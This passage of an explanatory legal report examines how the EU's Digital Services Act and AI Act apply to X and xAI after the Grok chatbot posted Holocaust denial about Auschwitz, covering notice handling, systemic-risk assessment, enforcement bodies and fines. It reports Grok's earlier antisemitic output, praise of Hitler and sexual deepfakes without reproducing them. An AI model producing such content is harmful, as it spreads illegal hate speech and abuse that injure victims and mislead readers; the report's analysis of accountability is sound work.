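As of December 2026, the last confirmed official position dates from May, when the case was before investigating judges with a request to place five suspects under formal investigation. Schechner notes that this stage can last months or even years. The judges then decide separately for each offence and each suspect whether to order a trial, so they could send Musk to trial over the deepfakes and drop the charge over the Auschwitz post.

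## What EU rules require of X and Grok

A criminal court can impose a penalty for the post only if it finds a person responsible for it, but European regulators can act against the company. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets regulators fine an online platform for handling illegal content badly or neglecting the risks of its own service. They must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but not that anyone there knew what the post said.

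The DSA treats as illegal any content that EU law or a member state's law forbids, as long as the national law complies with EU law. It does not itself make Holocaust denial an offence. Article 24 bis makes the post illegal content in France, and the DSA governs what X had to do about it. A 2008 EU framework decision requires member states to punish some forms of Holocaust denial through their own criminal law.

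### How X should have handled a notice

Article 16 of the DSA requires every host to let people report illegal content electronically. Someone reporting the post would have had to link to it, explain why it was illegal, give a name and email address, and confirm that they were reporting it in good faith. X would then have had to acknowledge the report, reach a decision in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the person the outcome and how to challenge it.

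A notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about this post should have passed that test easily, because French courts have been convicting people for denying the gas chambers since the 1990s and the government called the post "manifestly illicit", according to Newsday. Hiding the post from users in France would have dealt with the breach of French law. X would not necessarily have had to delete it worldwide, because Holocaust denial is legal in some countries.

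Grok's post was online for at least 43 hours. The DSA sets no deadline in hours, while the EU's law on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order. X has signed a voluntary EU code on hate speech, whose signatories promise to review at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitoring groups within 24 hours.

However, the relevant delay starts when X was notified, not when the post was published. If a user reported the post on 17 November, X left it up for nearly two days afterwards, which is hard to call timely for such a clear case. If the first proper notice came from the French authorities on 19 November, X may have dealt with it within hours. The Auschwitz museum's public reply to Grok could have alerted X's staff, but it was not a report through X's own system. No timestamped report to X has become public.

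Records required by the DSA may also show who deleted the post. When a platform removes a user's post, it must give the user its reasons and send the decision to a public database that the European Commission manages. A matching entry would suggest that X removed the post as a moderator, because there would be no entry if xAI had deleted its own post. Entries leave out personal data, so finding the right one among X's many removals could be difficult.

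If X argued that these duties did not apply because Grok's reply was not a user's post, it would undermine its own claim to a host's exemption from liability, which covers only material that users supply.

If Grok's account does count as a user, X would have to suspend it, after a warning, if it frequently posted manifestly illegal content. Grok's account was out of action for a time after the posts praising Hitler in July 2025, heise online reports. But a platform deciding on a suspension must consider the share of a user's posts that are illegal, as well as their number and gravity. That share would be tiny for an account that posted more than 300,000 replies a day, so the rule suits a person who keeps posting denial better than a chatbot that does so occasionally.

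### Grok as a systemic risk

Notices deal with one post at a time, usually after people have seen it. The DSA adds preventive duties for X and other very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms.

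Before the Auschwitz post, Grok had produced answers questioning the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, in May 2025, and praising Hitler, in July. A single false post is not in itself a systemic risk, but these earlier answers gave X good reason to treat antisemitic output as a recurring problem. A serious assessment would have tested Grok with the questions Holocaust deniers ask, in several languages and in both public threads and private chats.

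X does not seem to have assessed Grok. Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X's best defence is that Grok is a separate product. When Yaşar (2026) examined the question in January in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, the EU had not designated Grok as a very large platform in its own right. But Article 34 of the DSA also covers a platform's "related systems", a term the Act does not define. Yaşar argues that Grok probably qualifies because users can reach it inside X, and because Musk announced in 2025 that X and xAI would combine their data, models and staff. Vergnolle similarly concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system.

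Yaşar also sees a difficulty with this reading, because Parliament wrote the DSA mainly for content that outsiders put on a platform, and text generated by the platform's own system fits it awkwardly. Grok's public replies are still an easier case than its separate app, because Grok publishes them on X, where users read them.

Recent decisions suggest that the Commission would not accept a report that leaves Grok out. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million over a risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommendations could lead users through harmful sequences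 of videos, as *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains.

### Who enforces the DSA

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms. It shares responsibility for enforcing the notice rules with the regulator of the country where the platform has its European base. For X, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

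Arcom, the French regulator, cannot itself fine X under the DSA for leaving the post online. It can take complaints from people in France, pass them to the Irish regulator with its own opinion, and ask that regulator to investigate. It also approves French "trusted flaggers", expert groups whose notices platforms must handle first.

The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can add daily penalties if the company does not comply with its decision. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok faced a fine of up to 6 per cent of the turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. If the Commission treated X the same way, the maximum would be 6 per cent of SpaceX's turnover.

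### What the regulators did

In November 2025 the French government alerted Arcom to suspected breaches of the DSA. LDH and SOS Racisme announced on 20 November that they were preparing a joint referral to Arcom and a report to the police platform Pharos. They also criticised a Senate vote for a far-right National Rally amendment that would cut Arcom's funding. Arcom's main option was to pass the matter on, and it is not known to have made a public decision on the post.

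Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the same week that "Grok's output is appalling," according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). He added that the Commission was in touch with X because the company had to act against risks relating to Grok. Newman (2025), in *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*, confirms that Regnier was responding to the denial of the gas chambers. His remark was a political judgment, not a finding that X had broken the law, and the Commission did not confirm to the news site Euractiv that further measures would follow.

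It is unclear how formal this contact was. In January 2026 Regnier mentioned an earlier request for information about Grok's Holocaust material, according to The Record's *EU looking ‘very seriously’ at taking action against X over Grok*. The only such request in the Commission's account of the case was sent on 19 September 2025, two months before the post, and included questions about Grok's antisemitic output that summer. Regnier may have meant that request, in which case the Commission may have raised the November post with X only informally.

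The Commission responded much more strongly to the sexual deepfakes. In early January it ordered X to keep "all internal documents and data relating to Grok", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes*. The order came less than two months after the Auschwitz post and was broad enough to cover records of how Grok wrote that post and who deleted it, if those records still existed.

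On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok's deployment on X. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X sent it a special report on Grok before launching features with a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The scope of these proceedings does not mention Holocaust denial. The announcement refers to illegal content "such as" sexual images, and to gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. The full press release, which IT-Online reproduces, mentions the antisemitic posts of mid-2025 only as background. However, the dissemination of illegal content is a general category that includes Holocaust denial in France, so the Commission could use the November post as evidence that X neglected the risks of Grok. It has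 not announced that it is doing so.

An older case may be a better fit for the delay in removing the post. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X after signs that hate speech and terrorist content had spread there following the Hamas attacks on Israel, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. These proceedings cover how X handles notices and whether it has enough moderators. The Commission has since dealt with different parts of them separately:

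| Subject | Opened | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and illegal content on X | December 2023 | No decision known |
| Blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025; X is challenging it in court |
| X's recommendation system, including its switch to one based on Grok | December 2023, extended January 2026 | No decision known |
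| Grok's deployment on X | January 2026 | Still open on 3 December 2026 |

The fine was the first under the DSA, but it did not concern Grok's answers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

In her article of 3 December, Vergnolle treats the Grok investigation as still open and calls it a test of the whole system. If the Commission cannot enforce the DSA over sexual images of children, whose illegality is hardly in doubt, she sees little hope of enforcing it over more contested material. Holocaust denial falls between the two, because it is clearly illegal in France but the American government regards punishing it as an attack on free speech.

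While these proceedings are open, national regulators cannot enforce the DSA against X for the same suspected breaches. This limits Arcom and its Irish counterpart but not the French investigating judges, who are applying criminal law.

### What the AI Act adds

The DSA applies to X as a platform, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to xAI as the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. Developers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The summary could help answer LDH's question about what Grok had learned from, though it would not show which text led to a particular reply.

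The Act has stricter rules for the most powerful models, those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberately hostile prompts, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice concentrates on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a single false answer about history would probably not qualify as a systemic risk.

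These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. If the post came from Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI still had time to comply. If it came from Grok 4.1, released on the day of the post, the duties probably applied already, but the Commission had no power to fine xAI for ignoring them.

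This timetable helps to explain why the Commission turned to the DSA in January 2026. As heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* points out, the Commission had no direct leverage over AI systems like Grok at the time. The DSA and the AI Act also overlap. Yaşar explains that when a model is part of a very large platform that complies with the DSA, the AI Act's preamble presumes that the Act's systemic-risk duties are met, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA does not cover. X's failure to assess Grok could therefore also weaken xAI's position under the AI Act.

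The AI Act does not ban Holocaust denial either. It prohibits certain uses of AI, and a new ban on tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect in early December 2026. The EU has not created a similar ban for denial, so whether denial is legal still depends on each country's law.

### A regulator's order and a criminal conviction

The Commission can change how Grok works across the EU. It can accept binding promises from X or order it to end a breach, and in urgent cases it can impose temporary measures before a final decision. X might have to test Grok on denialist questions, strengthen the check before publication or stop public replies on some subjects. A French criminal court deciding whether someone committed Holocaust denial would rule on the words of one post and could not use that ruling to redesign the chatbot.

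The possible fines also differ greatly. The Commission's €120 million fine in 2025 was more than 2,600 times the French maximum of €45,000 for Holocaust denial. But the Commission cannot convict or imprison anyone. If it fined X over Grok, it would be punishing a failure to manage risks, and the decision might not mention Auschwitz.

The Commission also has an advantage in getting evidence, because it can demand records from X and fine the company for refusing, without asking the American Justice Department for help. However, the French judges would not automatically receive those records, which might show what the company did about Grok in general but not what any one person knew about the post.

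X can contest the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the €120 million fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court. Five months before applying, the department had refused to help the French prosecutors.
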